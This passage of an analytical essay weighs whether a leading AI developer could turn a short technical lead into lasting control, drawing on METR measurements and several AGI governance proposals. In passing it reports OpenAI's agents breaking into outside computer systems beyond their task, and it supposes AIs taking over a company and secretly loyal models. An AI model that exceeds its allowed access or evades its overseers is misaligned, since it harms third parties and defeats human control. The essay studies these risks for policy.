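The 2019 model also assumed that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, because the same kinds of people and institutions would still be keeping the secrets. It assumed, too, that a leader could go about five years without selling its innovations, living on money from investors, a parent company or a government. Kokotajlo's example was DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year.

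The leading AI companies of 2026 do sell their products. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had been growing eightfold a year in 2026. He points out that revenue also pays for compute. A company that stopped selling would therefore lose a source of money for chips that its competitors still had, unless investors or a government replaced it.

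Selling access to a model also exposes it to distillation, in which another developer trains its own model on the answers. A spy at Los Alamos had to copy or remember documents, but a developer can automate its questions to a rival's model, so leaks of this kind can grow as fast as the AI industry does.

But a company can sell one model and keep a better one for its own research, and distillation can copy only the model on sale. Kokotajlo's assumptions about leaks and sales have therefore failed for released models, but they could still hold for unreleased models and the methods used to build them.

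### What a few months are worth

If an ability doubles every *d* months, a developer that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*d*) times as much of it as its rival. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how large an advantage leads of three and seven months give at this and other doubling times.

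| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 months (half the present speed) | 1.3 times | 2.0 times |
| 3.6 months (the present speed) | 1.8 times | 3.8 times |
| 1.8 months (twice the present speed) | 3.2 times | 15 times |
| 11 days (ten times the present speed) | About 320 times | About 710,000 times |

The last row shows why people worry about a takeoff, but the table assumes that the lead stays the same length as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo found this mistake in his own argument. If the leader and the follower both speed up tenfold, a three-month lead shrinks to nine days and the factor stays at 1.8. The factor grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals.

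METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A model seven months behind one with a 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about seven hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). A developer with a seven-month lead would then have a time horizon 3.4 to 4.5 times as long as its rival's. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

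A model that can do tasks four times as long does not make its developer four times as powerful. A follower might be able to divide a 27-hour task into four shorter ones and make up the gap with little more than extra supervision. But dividing the task would not help if it needed a skill that the follower's model lacks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Nobody knows, for example, whether each doubling of task length is the same amount of improvement.

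Most of METR's tasks also have results that can be checked. METR has started to test judgment as well, and models have done worse at it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A government planning to dominate its rivals would need good judgment at least as much as good code.

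### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Evidence from inside the companies conflicts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

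Less than two months later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true, since AI might do much of the work needed to keep progress at its usual rate. But Kavukcuoglu gave his view in an interview, while the October report relied on measurements.

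METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff reached this estimate after spending eleven weeks with the company's internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and they guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

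The main published measurement of faster AI progress uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

Outsiders cannot check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kokotajlo's model describes this kind of hoarding.

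In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out step by step that a doubling of total progress implies a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
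2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the work done, so a doubling or tripling of output takes four to nine times as much work.
3. New methods become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits. However, the calculation depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work mattered more than chips, a smaller increase would be enough. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

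Cotra notes that if the acceleration continued, it would lead to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that it had seen nothing that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic also removed that part of the analysis. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks the assessment strongly suggests that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately supports the idea that progress will then keep accelerating. Even if progress doubles in speed without running short of compute, a shortage could come later, and some methods may work only at training scales that nobody can yet reach.

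Epoch AI has also found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than it appears from the headline figures.

The difference in speed between companies matters more for control than the speed itself. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and then doubles its speed for a year. If its rival stays at the old speed, the leader makes two years of progress while the rival makes one, and the rival ends the year 15 months behind. If the rival also doubles its speed, it can cover the original gap in six weeks.

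Anthropic has not clearly pulled ahead this way. In October 2026, after a year in which its progress was supposedly twice as fast, its best public model was level with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. The public evidence does not show whether this is because OpenAI also sped up, Anthropic was catching up, or Anthropic's real lead is in models it has not released.

### From a technical lead to control

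The last step of Bostrom's argument is the hardest to test, because nobody has ever had a superintelligence. The leader's rivals would include states with nuclear weapons, which could retaliate even if they were far behind in everything else. A country with 300 warheads would still have six after a first strike that destroyed 98 per cent of them. Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines, which are hard to find. AI might help to find the submarines, disrupt the orders to fire or shoot down the missiles. But the attack would have to succeed almost completely at the first attempt, and the leader's government would have to trust a plan it could not rehearse. The United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union even when it was the only country with the bomb.

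A leader also has to turn its knowledge into machines. Suppose a new weapon takes one year to design and two years to build and test. AI that designs ten times as fast would cut the total from three years to just over two. Stealth aircraft took about six years to get from the first test flight to service. AI might eventually speed up construction and testing too, but somebody would first have to build the robots and factories.

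Cyberattacks are the most likely way for a short lead to matter, because they don't require a factory. But one reader of Kokotajlo's *Review* argued that a software advantage has to produce some capability outside software before it becomes a strategic threat.

Rivals can also form a coalition, which Kokotajlo's model treats as one more project that can pool its members' private innovations. If a leader has 60 private innovations and three rivals have 30 each, a coalition of the three would have 90 with no overlap, more than the leader's 60, but only 30 if all three had found the same ones. Kokotajlo doubts that such coalitions would be easy to form, because he thinks AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face.

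A coalition could, however, limit the leader without doing research, by withholding chips, manufacturing equipment or rare earth metals. Rivals might also use sabotage. Speed still favours the leader, because governments would need time to notice the danger and agree on a response. At the doubling time METR currently estimates, the tasks that AI can do become about ten times as long in a year.

A company would have to contend with its own government before any foreign rival. Christiano doubted that a small group could outcompete the world. He told Kokotajlo that a major power might well pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think the same of a company. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective, not fighting it. He usually assumed that the AIs had already taken over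 the company. In that case, the company's owners would have lost control before the government did.

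## Proposals for one project, several projects or a joint one

Since 2024, writers and officials have proposed several ways to organise the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They disagree about who should be in charge and how to keep others out.

| Proposal | Who would be in control | What would keep others out | Historical model |
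|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The American government, working with private companies | Secrecy, tight security and a head start | The Manhattan Project |
| Deterrence by sabotage | No single state | The threat of attacks on any bid for sole control | Nuclear deterrence |
| Several Western projects | Competing companies under government rules | Security standards | Ordinary regulated industries |
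| Joint project | The United States, with a limited say for its partners | Membership rules | Intelsat |
| Pacing | Separate companies, with outside evaluators | Export controls on chips | Bank supervision |

### A national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would take charge of AGI development by about 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work for the Pentagon. Their best researchers would move to a secure site, and the government would guard model weights and methods as military secrets. Close allies would take part under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would get access to AI for peaceful uses if they accepted limits on their own programmes.

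The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was less specific. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote its recommendation that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission wanted long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for their supplies under defence rules. It did not say that one organisation should do the work. "Manhattan Project" can mean an effort with a great deal of money and urgency, or a single project with one chain of command.

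The comparison with the bomb is weakest in how the projects would start. In 1942 no private company was trying to build an atomic bomb, so Groves did not have to take over anyone's business. A national AI project would have to merge or direct companies that already have models, customers and investors, while Chinese developers are only months behind. The promise to allies also has a poor precedent. Three years after the Quebec Agreement, Congress stopped the government from sharing nuclear information with Britain.

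### Why winning the race might not make a country safe

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They point out that this would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and that the new system would have to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. They argue that a race for such a system would be extremely dangerous even for the winner.

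China and Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. But the case for racing depends on governments understanding the stakes. A project this large would be almost impossible to hide, and if rivals had a real chance of winning, the United States might lose.

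If the project succeeded, the state that built the system could still lose control of it. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten that state, and a race leaves little time to develop safeguards. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people directing it would gain enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that.

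They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that holds back alone gets 0, and one that races alone gets only 3, because winning is itself dangerous. Holding back is then better if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If racing alone gave 5, racing would be better however trustworthy the other side was.

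Inspections could raise each side's confidence above that threshold, but they would not help if a government believed it could win the race safely. The argument therefore depends on persuading leaders that winning is dangerous, which many people who want to race do not believe.

Katzke and Futerman also expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would have little connection with the wider economy. This was doubtful by 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic sell general-purpose models to the public and use similar models in their own research. An inspector might have to tell a commercial training run from a military one when a single run could serve both purposes.

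### Would rivals sabotage a bid for sole control?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which starts from the same danger. But they think the threat of attack could keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the effort, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They propose making the threat more stable by agreeing on how each side would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what each side is doing.

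Sabotage could prevent a monopoly just by delaying the leading programme. A rival six months behind would catch up if it could delay the leader by six months. During the Second World War, Allied attacks on the heavy-water plant in Norway hindered German reactor work, and American bombing and removal of uranium supplies later slowed the Soviet bomb, though neither programme stopped.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is less convincing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. A state that relied on sabotage would have to strike first, at a project that had not yet harmed anyone, and the victim might treat the sabotage as an act of war. The attacking state might also not know when to strike, because AI improves gradually and there may be no obvious point at which ordinary competition becomes a bid for sole control.

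Governments have underestimated some secret programmes, such as Soviet biological weapons, and overestimated others, as with the missile gap. A state that overlooked a rival's AI project would fail to act, while one that overestimated it might bomb a country that was not racing. Bombing a data centre would also achieve little once copies of the finished weights were stored elsewhere.

The threat of attack may still discourage a large, visible project, because governments can fear an attack without being certain of it. It is less likely to stop several companies from gradually improving their models in data centres across many places.

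### One Western project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought consider the narrower question of whether the United States and its allies, if they are going to develop AGI, should do so in one project or several. Their paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how each option would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

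A merger would remove much of the pressure on Western companies to release models before their competitors. Some might remain, because teams inside one project can compete too. But competition can also improve safety, since companies have a reason to expose one another's faults and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A government could regulate the worst effects of competition without merging the companies.

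A single project could widen or narrow the West's lead over China. It could pool all the Western compute and build a larger lead, which would give it time to slow down later. Parrack's estimate of the diminishing returns from extra compute implies that a merger of three equal companies would work about 1.8 times as fast as any one of them. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel much of that gain. China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, even with a larger lead.

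Guarding one project instead of several could make theft less likely. Suppose three companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of losing their weights to spies. The chance that at least one loses them is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³), so a single project would be safer if its risk was below 49 per cent. But foreign spies would concentrate on it, perhaps before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could instead help several companies to reach a high standard of security, or require them to.

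Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power, perhaps by secretly training the AI to be loyal to that group. The project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to notice and expose wrongdoing, and less reason to sell its best models to anyone else. It would probably also work closely with the government, so the two would no longer hold each other in check.

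The government could reduce the danger by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or buy media companies. But the people in charge could later drop these rules, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive, whatever its managers prefer.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would probably do more harm than good, though they stress that they are very uncertain. Events since 2024 support their doubts about a merger more than their hopes for competition. Three American companies have stayed nearly level at the frontier of AI, so none has sole control. But on 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

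*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models the danger of competition between teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution. Precautions make a disaster less likely but slow the team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution finishes first. If the teams know one another's skill and regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, the most skilled team takes only as many precautions as it can while still finishing first.

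If the teams' skill levels are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). Precaution in the model equals the chance of a safe outcome, so the chance averages 33 per cent with two teams and 17 per cent with five. If three Western companies facing one Chinese rival merged, the number of teams would fall from four to two, and the average chance of a safe outcome would rise from 20 to 33 per cent.

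The result depends heavily on how much the teams dislike losing. If each thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own, the two-team figure rises to 58 per cent. The model leaves out regulators and customers who might avoid an unsafe product. It supports the claim that close competition discourages caution, but its percentages are not forecasts. It also suggests a drawback of openness, because teams that know how close their rivals are have more reason to cut corners.

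### An international project modelled on Intelsat

Allied governments could run AGI development together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the shared satellite system. The United States would make the everyday decisions. Other member countries would have real influence over a few important ones, and countries outside the project would share the benefits.

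Limiting the partners' influence should make the plan easier for an American government to accept and reduce the risk of slow decisions. Forethought expects the plan would still make a catastrophe much less likely than a purely American project would. It wants allies involved partly because the first project to build AGI could turn into something like a world government. It therefore recommends that democratic countries run the project under interim rules that they would replace later. It also wants countries outside the project to receive credible promises that they would keep their sovereignty.

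The partners would have more bargaining power than Intelsat's European members had in 1964, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply equipment and parts that the United States needs. But they would be less certain of what they were getting. An Intelsat member could tell whether its telephone calls went through, while a junior partner in an AGI project might not know whether the Americans were keeping a better model for themselves. The United States also needs partners less than it did for satellites, because Intelsat needed ground stations and customers abroad to be useful, whereas an AI model works without foreign members.

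The same series suggests that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research and development. Companies could keep improving helpful abilities, such as forecasting, and would have less reason to oppose the project. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote much of the series, and his colleagues are unsure whether developers can separate the dangerous abilities from the helpful ones. A model that writes good software for customers can probably write software for AI research.

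Another idea in the series is an international convention that would begin when AI reached agreed levels of ability. The United States would pause frontier development for a month while governments drafted treaties. At the gaps measured in 2026, it would still be ahead after the pause, but progress would be much faster by the time the convention began. If the length of tasks AI can do were doubling every 11 days, a rival that kept working would finish the month with AI that could do tasks almost seven times as long. Forethought has no current plans to take this research further and describes the series as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

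### Slowing down without merging

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes to keep the companies separate but limit how fast they advance. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. An extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce such risks, he thought, because researchers now had models advanced enough to learn from. His plan has three steps:

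1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

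Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The model for it is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. The second step needs government help, partly because competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit the pace of frontier development and set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither possible nor desirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He would therefore keep the export controls on chips.

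A speed limit would affect control as well as safety. Rapid self-improvement is the most likely way for one company to turn a lead of weeks into a lasting one, so a limit on every company would make sole control less likely. The limit would have to cover unreleased models, which outsiders cannot see, so the plan needs evaluators inside the companies.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf agrees that competition for customers and investors encourages recklessness, but points out that Anthropic currently leads and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company gains if everyone slows down and keeps the same order. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. His November proposal partly answers Karpf, because in it he asks for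 laws. But until Congress passes one, Anthropic decides how far to follow the plan.

### What the American government has done

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI research. The mission uses the national laboratories, as the Manhattan Project did, but it does not put frontier AI under one command. It funds hundreds of separate projects, and its purpose is to speed up science, not to build AGI before anyone else. The department has signed agreements with many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which remain competitors.

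The government has also left the leading companies separate in its approach to safety. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

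- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord mentions possible future laws.

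The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in early December the companies each agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

The accord comes closest to the first step of Amodei's plan, but an outside auditor may not have the continuing access of an embedded evaluator. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast companies may advance or requires them to share their technology. Chinese developers are not part of it. The American government has taken a small step towards Amodei's third goal by agreeing to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

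### Calls for public ownership

Some politicians and commentators want the state to own part or all of the AI companies. In June 2026, Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both expressed interest in public stakes in these companies (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026). Trump described the idea as making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). By November the government had not settled the matter, and fears of a collapse in AI investment had also prompted a debate about bailouts.

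The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control. Adam Thierer replies to such demands in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution, especially in communications, has led to calls for central control or public ownership in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that even partial ownership would concentrate more power in Washington.

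These objections apply more strongly to full nationalisation than to small stakes. If the government bought 10 per cent of each leading company, it would get a share of the profits and perhaps some influence over management, but the companies would still compete and keep secrets from one another. Even under full public ownership, the government could run more than one project. In 1952 the American government, which already owned the Los Alamos laboratory, opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in California to compete with it.
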